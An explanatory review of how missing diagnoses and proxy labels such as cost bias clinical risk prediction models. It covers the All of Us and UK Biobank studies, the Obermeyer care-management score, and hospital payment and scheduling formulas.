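The 2024 preprint by Zink, Luan and Chen, *Access to care improves EHR reliability and clinical risk prediction model performance*, covers 134,513 participants in the American research program All of Us who had answered a survey about access to care and whose health records the program held. *Nature Health* published the study in 2026 as *Access to care affects electronic health record reliability and AI-driven disease prediction*.

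In the 12 months before the survey, about 46 percent of participants had neither struggled to afford care nor delayed it. Zink and colleagues call this group "standard care". Forty-three percent had trouble with the cost, 35 percent had delayed care, and many reported both. Half of the White participants were in the standard care group, compared with 39 percent of Black participants and about a third of Hispanic participants.

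For each of 37 health conditions, the researchers counted the participants who said they had it but had no such diagnosis anywhere in their record. The share whose diagnosis was missing was significantly higher among people with low access to care for 29 of the 37 conditions.

Many of the gaps are small. Among people who reported hypertension, 47 percent of those with low access had no record of it, compared with 41 percent of those with standard care. For depression, the shares were 64 and 60 percent. Low-access participants were missing 2.0 diagnoses on average, compared with 1.7 for those with standard care. They also reported more illness for their age, so part of this difference may be because they had more diagnoses that could go missing. In a regression across all conditions, low access lowered the chance that a condition appeared in the record by about 1 percent, or 2 percent when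 only the last year of the record counted. The second figure is more relevant to the many prediction models that look back only a year or so.

Records appear to miss many hypertension cases in both groups, and the difference between the groups is much smaller. If the patients' reports are correct, records capture 59 percent of cases among people with standard care and 53 percent among people with low access. Under the rule from the previous section, a cutoff of 12 percent recorded risk would then correspond to a true risk of 20 percent in the first group and 23 percent in the second. People with low access would still have to be sicker to qualify, but the gap is far smaller than in the invented example, where the true risks were 15 and 24 percent.

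All of Us usually gets records only from the provider through which a person enrolled, so a missing diagnosis may be on file elsewhere. Yang, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation into EHR data coverage in the All of Us Research Program*, linked the records of 246,128 participants to insurance claims from a company that holds claims for over 80 percent of Americans. They counted diagnosis, procedure and drug codes month by month, and 59 percent of the codes fell in months when only one of the two sources had any codes for that patient. People with lower incomes and less education had relatively more of their data in the claims, so some of the gap that Zink and colleagues found may come from care at other providers. Uninsured people had relatively more of their data in the health records, as expected, because nobody files claims for them.

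Patients' own reports are also an uncertain standard. *Comparison of health measures between survey self-reports and electronic health records* (Carey, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared 39 conditions in the surveys and medical records of 116,288 American veterans and service members. Positive agreement, which is twice the number of people with the condition in both sources divided by the total of the two sources' counts, ranged from 6.4 to 56.3 percent. Mental health conditions appeared more often in the records, and short-lived ones such as bladder infections more often in the surveys. These disagreements don't show which source was wrong. Earlier studies that Carey and colleagues cite found good agreement for diabetes, hypertension and cancer, so the hypertension gap in All of Us is probably more trustworthy than the depression gap.

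The wording of the question also matters. The veterans' survey asked respondents whether a health professional had told them they had a condition. All of Us asked, "Including yourself, who in your family has had" the condition, and did not mention a doctor, so participants could report something that no clinician had confirmed.

A larger problem is that people can only report an illness they know about. Someone who has never had a blood glucose test will probably not report diabetes and will have no code for it in their record. The survey and the record then agree, so the comparison counts nothing as missing. This method therefore can't detect illnesses that have gone undiagnosed because of poor access to care.

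### A diabetes model with similar AUCs and different sensitivities

Zink and colleagues also tested whether a model performs worse for people with low access to care. They took 52,046 participants with no record of type 2 diabetes and predicted whether a diabetes diagnosis would enter the record within two years. The inputs were two years of diagnoses, laboratory results and vital signs, the number of procedures and medications, and age, gender, race and ethnicity. The better of their two models, a form of logistic regression, had an overall AUC of 0.754. The AUC was lower for the groups with cost problems or delayed care, but the differences were not statistically significant.

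The researchers then chose the cutoff that maximized Youden's J, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the model does not flag. At that cutoff, the model found 66.4 percent of new diabetes cases in the standard-care group, but 57.0 percent in the delayed-care group and 58.2 percent in the cost-constrained group. Specificity was slightly higher in the low-access groups.

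A model can have the same AUC in two groups and still miss more cases in one of them. A group's AUC depends only on how the scores of its sick members rank against those of its healthy members, so lowering everyone's score by the same amount doesn't change it. But the cutoff stays the same, so the model misses some sick people whose scores were just above it and are now below it.

Suppose that healthy people's scores follow a bell curve around 0 and sick people's scores follow one around 1, both with a standard deviation of 1, and that the cutoff is 0.5. In a second group, everyone's score is 0.25 lower.

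| | AUC | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First group | 0.76 | 69% | 69% |
| Second group, scores 0.25 lower | 0.76 | 60% | 77% |

Comparing AUCs would show no problem, but a hospital using this cutoff would miss 31 percent of the cases in the first group and 40 percent in the second.

This happens often with real models. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 117 chest X-ray models at two hospitals. None had a significant difference in AUC between race groups within a hospital, but with the same cutoff for everyone, false alarm rates differed significantly between race groups in 107 of the models at one hospital and 54 at the other. Because these models read images instead of health records, the results illustrate how the measures behave but don't explain why the diabetes model's sensitivity differed.

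A uniform drop in scores explains only part of the diabetes result. In the table, specificity rises almost as much as sensitivity falls, but in the low-access groups it rose by only about 2 points. That estimate is based on the reported gaps of 9.4 points in sensitivity and 3.6 points in balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity). The model probably also ranked these patients somewhat less accurately.

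Age is another possible cause. The low-access groups were younger, with average ages of 45 and 50 against 58, and a model that uses age will tend to give younger people lower scores for diabetes even if their records are perfect. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) makes the general point that even the best possible model usually performs differently in groups whose data differ. But the younger groups later had slightly more recorded diabetes than the standard-care group (0.7 against 0.6 percent), so lower scores would not have matched their risk.

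The gap in sensitivity is also much less certain than the published confidence intervals suggest. Zink and colleagues give an interval of 56.3 to 57.7 percent for the delayed-care group, for example. But sensitivity is calculated only among people diagnosed with diabetes, who make up about 130 (0.7 percent) of the 18,626 people in that group. With 130 people, the interval around 57 percent is roughly 48 to 66 percent. Using all 18,626 participants in the calculation gives the published width. When only diagnosed people are counted, the margin of error on the 9.4-point gap is about 11 points either way, so chance alone could have produced the gap.

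Zink and colleagues could not check the outcome labels either. The sensitivity calculation leaves out undiagnosed cases, so if these were more common among people with low access, the model's true sensitivity for that group is probably lower than the reported 57 or 58 percent.

### The two remedies

The researchers first added an input to the model for whether the person had standard care, which could help if people with low access have a higher risk of diabetes that the other inputs don't capture. The AUC didn't change, and sensitivity rose slightly in the delayed-care group.

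Adding the participants' self-reported conditions helped much more. Sensitivity in the cost-constrained group rose from 58.2 to 69.4 percent, above the original model's 66.4 percent for people with standard care, and the gaps between the groups shrank greatly or disappeared. The AUCs of the low-access groups also rose, but not significantly. The improvement is small in numbers of people, because 11.2 points of about 160 cases is about 18 more cases detected.

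Another reason for caution is that some of the "new" cases may have been people who already had diabetes and said so in the survey, but whose provider entered the code later. The survey's list of conditions included type 2 diabetes and prediabetes, and the researchers write that they added all the self-reported conditions. They excluded people with diabetes in the record, but apparently not people who reported having it. Identifying such people is useful to a hospital, but much easier than predicting who will develop the disease. Zink and colleagues also acknowledge that clinics rarely have survey data like this.

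### Blood tests that didn't depend on a doctor

Testing everyone's blood can reveal illness that patients don't know about. UK Biobank, a research project, enrolled about 500,000 volunteers aged 40 to 70 between 2006 and 2010 and tested their blood whether or not a clinician would have ordered a test. *The impact of population-level HbA1c screening on reducing diabetes diagnostic delay* (Young, McGovern and colleagues, 2022) reports that the project didn't share the blood glucose results with participants or their doctors, so the test could not itself lead to a diagnosis.

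Jeong, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *The Label Is Not the Disease*, studied 186,449 participants whose general practice records covered at least the year before enrollment. They required a glycated hemoglobin of at least 6.5 percent for diabetes, two separate estimates of how fast the kidneys filter blood below the usual threshold of 60 for chronic kidney disease, and hemoglobin below 12 grams per deciliter in women and 13 in men for anemia.

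They then checked whether each person with such a result had any earlier sign of the condition in the data: a diagnosis code, the participant's own mention of the illness at enrollment or, for diabetes and anemia, a relevant medication. "Recognized" in the table means that a diagnosis code or, for diabetes and anemia, a prescription appeared after the result.

| | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
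|---|---|---|---|
| Participants with a result in the disease range | 6,663 | 1,967 | 7,600 |
| Of these, no earlier record of the condition | 1,245 (19%) | 628 (32%) | 4,694 (62%) |
| Of those without a record, recognized within five years | 81% | 55% | 31% |

The share of cases that records capture therefore varies far more between diseases than it did between access groups in All of Us. An anemia model would have labels for only 38 percent of the people whose blood tests showed the disease, compared with 81 percent for a diabetes model.

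Between 85 and 97 percent of the people without a record, depending on the condition, later had the same kind of test at their general practice, so most were within reach of a doctor. In practices in England and Wales, 81 percent of the people with a diabetes-range result at enrollment had a recorded diagnosis or prescription within a year of the practice's first abnormal result. The figure was only 37 percent for kidney disease and 38 percent for anemia. Even after the practice had a second abnormal result at least 90 days later, only 36 percent of those still unrecorded for kidney disease and 24 percent for anemia were recognized in the following year.

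Some of these missing diagnoses may reflect sensible medical judgment. A clinician may decide that a result just past the threshold needs no diagnosis, and the share of anemia cases with a recorded diagnosis within five years rose with severity, from 23 percent of the mildest to 54 percent of the most severe. But caution about borderline values doesn't easily explain why nearly half of the most severe cases had no recorded diagnosis after five years.

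The study's main weakness is that it relied on a single blood test, and some abnormal results don't last. UK Biobank retested a small number of participants in 2012 and 2013. Among those whose first result was in the disease range and who still had no record of the condition, the second result was also in that range for 10 of 23 people for diabetes, 43 of 61 for kidney disease, and only 117 of 452 for anemia. Doctors had not diagnosed these people in the meantime, so they probably include many of the mildest cases. Still, much of the anemia missing from the records may have been temporary.

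Young and colleagues had earlier studied diabetes in largely the same participants and counted an abnormal test at the practice as a diagnosis, even if no diagnosis code followed. People with undiagnosed diabetes waited a median of 2.2 years for a diagnosis, and 88 percent had one by the end of a median follow-up of 7.3 years. In both studies, doctors eventually found most cases of diabetes.

### Who gets a diagnosis

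Missing anemia diagnoses were less common among participants from the most deprived neighborhoods and among non-white participants. If poor access were the main reason for missing diagnoses, these groups should have had the most. Among participants with anemia-range hemoglobin, 45 percent of those in the most deprived fifth of neighborhoods already had a record of anemia at enrollment, compared with 34 percent in the least deprived fifth. The figures were 57 percent for non-white participants and 36 percent for white participants.

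The same held for people who had no record at enrollment. Within five years, doctors had recognized anemia in 36 percent of the most deprived and 25 percent of the least deprived participants, and in 44 percent of non-white and 30 percent of white participants. Jeong and colleagues found that the most deprived and non-white participants did not have worse anemia. Inherited blood disorders such as sickle cell disease count as anemia in the diagnosis codes and are more common among non-white participants, but removing those codes only narrowed the ethnic difference from 14 to 11 percentage points.

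Diabetes showed no such pattern. About 81 percent of participants in the diabetes range had a record in both the most and the least deprived fifths, as did 78 percent of non-white and 82 percent of white participants. Non-white participants were recognised somewhat more slowly afterwards, after adjustment for other characteristics (hazard ratio 0.80), but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers also adjusted for severity. Young and colleagues found no clear link between ethnicity or deprivation and the time to diagnosis.

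Jeong and colleagues can't say why anemia was different. People in deprived areas may see a general practitioner more often for other reasons and so have more blood tests. People in the UK don't pay to see a general practitioner, so deprivation there may do less to keep them away than the costs that All of Us participants described. Participants who had been tested for anemia in the year before enrollment also had higher rates of recognition, which fits the idea that contact with doctors explains the difference.

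Whatever the reason diabetes went unrecorded, the gaps were predictable. Jeong and colleagues built a model that used only information such as age, sex, visits and prescriptions to estimate how likely a person with a diabetes-range result was to have a record of diabetes. Among the tenth of people with the lowest estimates, 20 percent had a record, compared with 98 percent in the highest tenth. Some of this is circular, because people with diagnosed diabetes see their doctors more often. But a prediction model has the same inputs, so it can learn to find people likely to have a diagnosis instead of people likely to be ill.

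### How many fewer people the models find

Jeong and colleagues measured the cost of this with a task called case finding, which means choosing which people without a diagnosis to test. They trained several versions of the same model on the records from before enrollment. All had identical inputs, and none could use the enrollment blood tests as an input. The versions differed in the label that they learned from, and in some cases in which participants they learned from:

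- The recorded label was whether the person had a record of the condition at enrollment.
- The measured label was the enrollment blood test, among people without a record.
- The combined label counted either of these as a case.
- The later-diagnosis label was whether doctors recognized the condition in the next five years, among people without a record.

The researchers then imagined testing the 10% of undiagnosed people with the highest scores, using participants the models had not been trained on. The results for gradient boosting, which adds up the predictions of many small decision trees, were as follows.

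| Cases found per 1,000 people tested | Diabetes | Kidney disease | Anemia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random testing | 8 | 4 | 30 |
| Recorded label | 15.2 | 13.2 | 64.7 |
| Combined label | 18.9 | 14.3 | 76.3 |
| Later-diagnosis label | 20.8 | 15.5 | 67.7 |
| Measured label | 20.5 | 17.1 | 91.6 |

The models trained on recorded diagnoses found 26 percent fewer cases of diabetes, 23 percent fewer of kidney disease and 29 percent fewer of anemia than the models trained on blood tests. The models trained on diagnoses were still two to four times better than random testing, so a hospital with nothing else would gain from using one.

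Missing labels explain only part of the shortfall, because the two models were also trained on different people. The recorded-label model was trained on everyone, including patients already under treatment, whose frequent visits and prescriptions may result from the diagnosis. The measured-label model was trained only on people without a recorded diagnosis. Comparing models trained on the recorded and combined labels is a fairer test of the effect of missing labels, because the participants are the same and only the labels differ. The model trained on recorded labels found 8 to 20 percent fewer cases than the one trained on combined labels.

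The result held up in most of the checks. It was similar when the researchers tested anywhere from 1 to 20 percent of people, and it appeared in 11 of 12 combinations of condition and record supplier. The gap grew when only clearer cases counted, which suggests that temporary or borderline results did not create it. For hemoglobin below 11, the recorded-label model found 48 percent fewer cases. Logistic regression gave similar results for diabetes and anemia. For kidney disease, it showed no gap at first because the measured-label model had too few cases for its many inputs. With fewer inputs, the gap was 17 percent.

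The choice of label also changed who would be tested. In the next table, recall is the share of a group's cases that the model selects, and precision is the share of selected people who are cases. Each cell gives the recorded-label model first and the measured-label model second.

| | Selected for testing | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, white | 9% → 7% | 18% → 18% | 1.3% → 1.6% |
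| Diabetes, non-white | 26% → 74% | 32% → 89% | 3.2% → 3.1% |
| Anemia, white | 9% → 9% | 18% → 28% | 5.9% → 8.8% |
| Anemia, non-white | 35% → 29% | 55% → 58% | 9.9% → 12.5% |

For diabetes, training on blood tests instead of recorded diagnoses helped only non-white participants. The model trained on blood tests found about 140 of their 157 unrecorded cases, while the model trained on diagnoses found about 50. To find those 140, the blood-test model recommended testing three-quarters of all non-white participants without a diagnosis. With either model, about 3 percent of the non-white participants recommended for testing had unrecorded diabetes, twice the rate among white participants recommended for testing. A clinic would still have to decide whether it could test that many people.

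Unequal recording can hardly explain this result, because the records captured diabetes at nearly the same rate in both groups. The difference comes more from how common undiagnosed diabetes was. Among participants with no record of diabetes, 2.6 percent of non-white participants and 0.7 percent of white participants had a blood test result in the diabetes range. The recorded-label model gave too little weight to this gap. The blood test may also exaggerate the gap somewhat, because glycated hemoglobin tends to be higher in South Asian and Black people than in white people with the same blood sugar level.

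For anemia, the model trained on recorded diagnoses already selected a large share of non-white participants, whose anemia doctors recognized more often. Training on measured anemia instead mainly helped white participants. It also raised recall from 12 to 23 percent among men and from 25 to 43 percent among people under 55. Which group loses from training on recorded diagnoses therefore depends on the disease, and it isn't always the group with worse access to care.

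### Testing a model against later diagnoses

Developers rarely have blood tests for everyone, so they usually check a model against the diagnoses that doctors make afterwards. For anemia, this would have led them to choose the wrong model. The model trained on later diagnoses had an AUC of 0.696 for predicting who would be diagnosed within five years, compared with 0.634 for the measured-label model. But for predicting who had anemia-range hemoglobin at enrollment, the measured-label model had the higher AUC, 0.710 compared with 0.628. Among the boosting models for the four labels, the one that best predicted later diagnoses was the worst at finding people who already had the condition.

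The two models were about equally good at finding existing diabetes, because doctors recognize most cases within a few years. But people diagnosed later often already had the illness. Among those whose diabetes was first recorded in the year after enrollment, 48 percent already had a diabetes-range result at enrollment, as did 29 percent of those first recorded in the second year. The All of Us model, which predicted new diabetes codes over two years, was probably also predicting late diagnosis in part.

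The researchers trained and tested the models only on UK Biobank participants, who are healthier and less deprived than the British population. The researchers also can't say how much patients would benefit from earlier discovery, since that depends on the effects of treatment.

Neither study covers people without records. Jeong and colleagues included only people who had been registered with a general practice for at least a year, and Zink and colleagues included only people whose records All of Us held. In the claims comparison by Yang and colleagues, 41 percent of the matched All of Us participants had no health record data in the program. Those gaps came from missing permissions, delays and online enrollment, so many of these participants may have had a doctor.

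## How did risk scores built on past spending and visits pass over sicker patients?

The UK Biobank models were trained on diagnoses, which doctors sometimes fail to make. Many risk scores that hospitals and insurers use are trained on the cost of a patient's care, which is even further removed from illness. Cost is a *proxy label*, a convenient recorded quantity that stands in for how much help a patient needs.

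The best-documented case is the commercial score in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019). Outside researchers rarely see how such products work, but this team had the score's inputs, its predictions and the outcome it was trained to predict, along with the patients' health records. The paper doesn't name the developer, but Wyden (2024), then chair of the Senate Finance Committee, identified it as Optum, a subsidiary of the insurer UnitedHealth Group.

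### The program and its score

The score helped choose patients for a care-management program, which gives people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra primary care appointments. Such programs are expensive, so health systems offer them to only a small share of patients. By industry estimates, scores like this rank about 200 million people in the United States each year.

At the large academic hospital in the study, the software scored each patient during the program's enrollment period. If a patient scored above the 97th percentile, the hospital automatically identified them for enrollment. It referred patients above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctors, who received background information and considered whether the program would help.

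Obermeyer and colleagues compared 6,079 patients who identified as Black with 43,539 who identified as White, using data from 2013 to 2015. All were primary care patients with insurance, 71 percent through commercial plans and 29 percent through Medicare.

The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, type of insurance, diagnosis and procedure codes, medications and detailed costs. It did not use race. It was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

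### Equal scores and unequal illness

At the 97th percentile of risk score, Black patients averaged 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients averaged 3.8. At the same score, Black patients' health records also showed systolic blood pressure 5.7 mmHg higher and glycated hemoglobin 0.6 percentage points higher. They had higher cholesterol, more severe anemia and worse kidney function as well. The researchers used earlier trials and long-term studies to estimate that the blood pressure gap implies a 7.6 percent difference in mortality and the glycated hemoglobin gap a 30 percent difference.

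The score predicted cost, the label it was trained on, well enough that a developer who checked its calibration on cost would have found almost nothing wrong. Black patients with the median score went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. In the top 5 percent of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059.

The score could predict cost accurately but measure illness poorly because insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions, and $1,144 less than White patients with the same specific conditions. As a result, at the automatic cutoff, Black patients had on average one more chronic condition than White patients.

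Black patients also had a different pattern of spending, with lower costs for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists and higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis. Lack of insurance can't explain this, since every patient was insured. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest transport, work and child care as barriers, along with discrimination and distrust. They cite a trial in which Black patients took up more of the recommended preventive care when randomly assigned a Black doctor.

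Comparing average costs and scores would not have revealed the problem. Black patients cost 12 percent more than White patients on average, and their average score was slightly higher, at the 52nd percentile compared with the 50th. But they had 58 percent more active conditions. They also made up 17.7 percent of the patients above the automatic cutoff and 11.9 percent of the sample, so a hospital that checked only whether Black patients were underrepresented would have missed the problem.

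A recent reanalysis suggests that the cost label also failed very sick White patients. The hospital's data are confidential, so Obermeyer and colleagues released artificial records with similar statistical patterns. In *Where Is a Prediction Model Miscalibrated, and for Whom?*, Modenesi, Chen and colleagues (2026) converted the score in those records into a prediction of chronic illness and grouped patients whose records pointed to similar levels of illness. They detected no overall error, but the predictions were too low for a group of very sick patients that made up a third of the data, and too high for the rest. Black patients were overrepresented in the very sick group, and a gap between Black and White patients remained within it.

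### What the 46.5 percent means

The study's best-known result is that removing the bias would raise the Black share of patients above the automatic cutoff from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. To estimate this, the researchers simulated swapping the White patient just above the cutoff with the Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions. They repeated this until the next pair was equally ill.

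The procedure uses each patient's actual number of conditions, which no model has in advance. It also moves only Black patients up, so a very sick White patient below the cutoff stays there. The 46.5 percent therefore measures how unequal the original ranking was, and a hospital is unlikely to reach it by installing a better model.

The researchers' experiment with labels gives a more realistic figure. They trained three models the same way on a random two-thirds of the data, using the same inputs and excluding race. One predicted total cost, one predicted avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and one predicted the number of chronic conditions active that year. In the remaining third, they looked at patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile on each model. The middle columns of the table show these patients' share of all costs and conditions.

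| Label | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The Black share nearly doubled from the first label to the last, while the other columns changed much less. A hospital that switched from total cost to chronic conditions would get somewhat worse at finding expensive patients but almost no worse at finding patients with avoidable costs. The avoidable-cost model did better than the total-cost model on every measure except total cost. A hospital seems to have little reason to prefer the total-cost model for a program meant to keep people out of the emergency room.

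Developers had reasons to choose cost as the label. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is in every claims database and needs no cleaning. The program was also partly meant to save money. The Society of Actuaries measured the accuracy of the ten most widely used scores, including this one, by how well they predicted cost, so a developer who switched to another label would probably have looked worse.

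### What doctors corrected

Doctors made the final decision for most patients, so they could have corrected for the score's errors. Obermeyer and colleagues compared the people who enrolled, 1.3 percent of the sample, with four simulated ways of filling the same number of places.

| Who enrolls | Black share | Share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Actual enrollment | 19.2% | 3.3% |
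| Random patients with the same scores | 18.3% | 3.4% |
| Patients with the most predicted conditions among those with the same scores | 26.9% | 6.4% |
| Highest predicted cost | 17.2% | 4.7% |
| Most predicted conditions | 29.2% | 7.6% |

The paper concludes that doctors corrected a small part of the bias, but even this may overstate their effect. The difference between 19.2 and 18.3 percent is about 12 people among roughly 1,300 enrollments, and the researchers' test gives a p-value of 0.83, so chance could easily explain it. The people who enrolled were also no sicker than random patients with the same scores.

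This doesn't necessarily mean the doctors chose badly. The simulations left out other factors that affected enrollment, such as the practice site and whether the person lived in a nursing home. Doctors may also have picked patients they thought would use the program, which a count of chronic conditions wouldn't show.

### The manufacturer's correction

After finishing the analysis, the researchers contacted the manufacturer, which repeated it on its own national data set of 3,695,943 commercially insured patients and found the same problem. By one measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores.

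The two teams then changed only the model's label, replacing it with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. This reduced the excess by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. The paper describes an unpaid collaboration to develop this into a better product and include it in a future version, but it doesn't report that the manufacturer released one.

The 84 percent reduction in bias is a strong result for such a small change. But the test favored the new label because that label partly predicted health, and the manufacturer measured the remaining bias in recorded chronic conditions. The test also could not detect conditions that no doctor had recorded.

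### Does counting diagnoses solve the problem?

The study counts a chronic condition only if a clinician has entered a diagnosis code. Black patients in the sample had more emergency visits and hospital stays than White patients but fewer outpatient visits (4.31 a year compared with 4.94), so they may have had fewer chances to get a routine diagnosis.

Suppose, to use invented figures, that records captured 90 percent of White patients' conditions and 80 percent of Black patients' conditions. The averages of 3.8 and 4.8 at the automatic cutoff would then correspond to true averages of 4.2 and 6.0, a gap of 1.8 conditions instead of 1.0. If diagnoses are missing in this way, the finding that the cost-based score was biased is stronger, but the remedy is weaker because a model trained on recorded conditions learns from the same incomplete records.

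It is unclear from the All of Us and UK Biobank studies how much this matters. In All of Us, poor access to care had only a small effect on whether a condition was recorded, but in UK Biobank the model trained on recorded diabetes missed most of the unrecorded cases among non-white participants. The UK Biobank results for anemia also showed that the errors don't always go in the same direction.

*Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (2024) gives the example of diabetes, where insurance affects who gets diagnosed. Models trained on diagnoses underestimated diabetes risk, and adding insurance status as an input made the predictions worse. This matches Yan's simulations, in which a group variable led the model to learn who gets recorded.

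A second study, *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care*, also supports the switch to chronic conditions. It uses a measure of how differently a model learns from two groups' data. Among high-risk patients, the difference between Black and White patients was 0.47 when total cost defined the high-risk group. The difference was no longer statistically significant when predicted chronic conditions defined it, although differences remained among low-risk patients. Like the first study, this one could not account for conditions that nobody had diagnosed.

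Test results can have the same problem, because someone has to order the test. If doctors tested Black patients only when they were more obviously ill, the Black patients with results would be sicker than Black patients in general, and the comparison would exaggerate the gap. If the sickest Black patients never got a test, the comparison would understate it. Glycated hemoglobin may also exaggerate the difference between the groups somewhat, as in UK Biobank. The blood pressure result is probably more trustworthy, because staff routinely take blood pressure at clinic visits.

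People without insurance have no claims, so a score built on claims can't rank them. Choosing a better label changes the order of the people already ranked but doesn't add anyone.

### Do the sickest patients benefit most?

Both the original score and the corrected one rest on the assumption, which Obermeyer and colleagues state openly, that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most from the program. Hospitals want to enroll the patients whom the program would help most, but identifying them directly requires estimating what would happen to each patient with and without it. Because that is much harder than predicting who will be ill, health systems rely on the assumption instead.

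The patients at highest risk may well not be the ones a program would help most. If the program would lower one patient's chance of a hospital stay next year from 40 to 36 percent, enrolling 100 such patients would prevent 4 stays. If it would lower another patient's chance from 20 to 10 percent, enrolling 100 patients like this one would prevent 10. Even a perfect risk score would rank the first patient above the second.

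The study doesn't test the assumption. The researchers checked that the program had no large effect on that year's health measures, because such an effect would have distorted their comparison of scores with health. Only 1.3 percent of the sample was enrolled, so the check is weak evidence of whether the program helps the people in it.

The paper first notes that these programs are widely considered effective at improving outcomes while reducing costs, but later explains that they don't reduce costs overall. They mainly prevent emergencies, and they increase spending on primary care and home health assistance. If the later account is right, total cost is a poor label even for a hospital that cares only about results, because a large part of it is spending that the program can't prevent.

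It isn't clear which way the assumption fails for people with poor access to care. They might gain more than others because the program would give them care they otherwise lack, or less if the problems with transport and work that keep them from the doctor also keep them from the program. A trial that enrolled patients at random across the whole range of scores could show which is true.

The evidence so far supports a narrower claim than the study's headline. The hospital said it prioritized patients by need, but the score ranked healthier White patients ahead of sicker Black patients. How much this harmed the Black patients' health is not yet known.

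### Hospital payments based on revenue and use of care

Public funding can depend on past use of care even without a trained model. In 2020 Congress gave hospitals and other providers COVID-19 relief funds, and the formulas for distributing the money relied heavily on past revenue. Revenue measures the care a hospital has sold, so it depends on prices and patients' insurance as well as their illnesses.

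Pragya Kakani, Amitabh Chandra and two researchers from the 2019 study examined the effect in COVID-19 hospital funding in a letter in *JAMA*. NBER's *Racial Disparities in COVID-19 Hospital Funding* reports that, among counties that got the same funding per resident, hospitals in those with many Black residents had greater COVID-related needs. The disparity was largest at high levels of funding. The researchers traced it to Black patients receiving less treatment for the same diagnosis, which brings in less revenue.

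The counties with more Black residents did receive more dollars, partly because of grants for heavily affected areas. Kakani explains the complaint in BloombergQuint's *U.S. Covid Funding Flaw Shortchanges Hospitals in Black Communities*: "You shouldn't need to be in worse health to get the same funding." SouthGATV's *Covid-19 relief fund allocation may shortchange Black communities, new research suggests* notes that the study projected some of the payments from hospitals' 2015 cost reports, so the study's figures are not exactly what hospitals received.

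Later findings on the relief money are more mixed. *Equity and the uneven distribution of federal COVID-19 relief funds* (2021) covers 2,709 hospitals, which had received an average of $25.7 million by early February 2021. Hospitals in communities with a very high share of Black residents received meaningfully more than the others. Fierce Healthcare reported that, according to researchers, hospitals treating many Black residents would have received substantially less than others if not for the "high-impact" payments, which went to hospitals with many COVID-19 patients.

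The government also made payments to safety-net hospitals, which treat many poor patients. *Enhanced COVID-19 Provider Relief, Hospital Finances, and Care for Medicare Inpatients* compares 311 hospitals that received high-impact or safety-net money with 244 that received only basic relief. The first group received an average of $15.4 million and the second $7.0 million. The first group also tended to have lower profit margins and more unpaid care, as the safety-net criteria required.

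Money reached hospitals in greater need when the government based payments on a different measure, such as the number of COVID-19 patients or the amount of unpaid care, but the match was imperfect. Cantor, Qureshi and colleagues (2021), in *Association Between COVID-19 Relief Funds and Hospital Characteristics in the US*, found that high-impact payments were larger for hospitals with more COVID-19 cases, but also for academic hospitals that had more assets before the pandemic. Critical access hospitals, which are small and mostly rural, received less.

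A permanent program has a similar weakness. Medicare and Medicaid pay hospitals $24 billion a year in "disproportionate share" payments to subsidize care for low-income patients. The amounts depend largely on measures such as the proportion of inpatients who have Medicaid, which doesn't count poor people who never reach the hospital.

Schpero and Chatterjee (2022), in *Structural Racial Disparities in the Allocation of Disproportionate Share Hospital Payments*, compared the quarter of counties with the largest share of Black residents with all other counties. The first group received more money, with $9 per resident from Medicare compared with $4, and $52 from Medicaid compared with $20. But counties in the first group were worse off than other counties at the same level of Medicare payments:

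- The share of residents without insurance was 2.5 percentage points higher.
- Unpaid care took up 2.0 percentage points more of hospitals' operating expenses.
- There were 76 more deaths before age 75 per 100,000 residents, compared with an average of 404 across all counties.

These are county averages, and many things besides hospital payments affect early death. The comparison shows that the payments don't keep up with need, but not that larger payments would save those lives. Schpero and Chatterjee recommend adding measures that don't depend on how much care people use. They report no change to the formula.

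### Medicare's payments to insurers

Medicare also uses risk scores to pay the private insurers that run Medicare Advantage plans. The score uses characteristics such as age and recorded diagnoses to predict what a member will cost, and the plan receives more for members with higher scores. The plan therefore receives less for a member whom no doctor has examined than for an equally sick member with a full set of recorded diagnoses.

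Insurers can respond by looking for more diagnoses to record. *'Unlinking' from the past* (2026), a white paper from the actuarial firm Milliman, describes the government's revisions for 2027, which address this. Among other things, they exclude diagnoses from audio-only appointments and from chart reviews without a linked visit. This should make it harder to raise a score through paperwork alone, but it could also lower the scores of members who mostly talk to their doctors by phone, if their diagnoses aren't recorded anywhere else.

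### Overbooked appointments

Clinics lose time when patients miss appointments, so some book two people into the same slot. If both come, one has to wait. Scheduling software predicts who is likely to miss an appointment and puts those patients in the overbooked slots or the ones right after. This keeps down the combined cost of patients' waiting time, the doctor's idle time and overtime.

Samorani, Harris and colleagues (2021), in *Overbooked and Overlooked*, studied scheduling at a large specialty clinic where Black patients had a higher predicted risk of not showing up. State-of-the-art scheduling made Black patients wait about 30 percent longer than other patients. Healthcare IT News, in *Study*, reports that the data covered about 40,000 appointments at an East Coast clinic and that removing socioeconomic inputs from the model did not eliminate the gap.

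The bias arises differently here than in the cost-based score, because a missed appointment is exactly what the clinic wants to predict. The predictions may well be accurate, but when the clinic schedules by them, a patient who missed earlier visits because of poor transport gets a worse appointment the next time. Long waits could plausibly lead to more missed visits, though Samorani and colleagues measured only the waiting.

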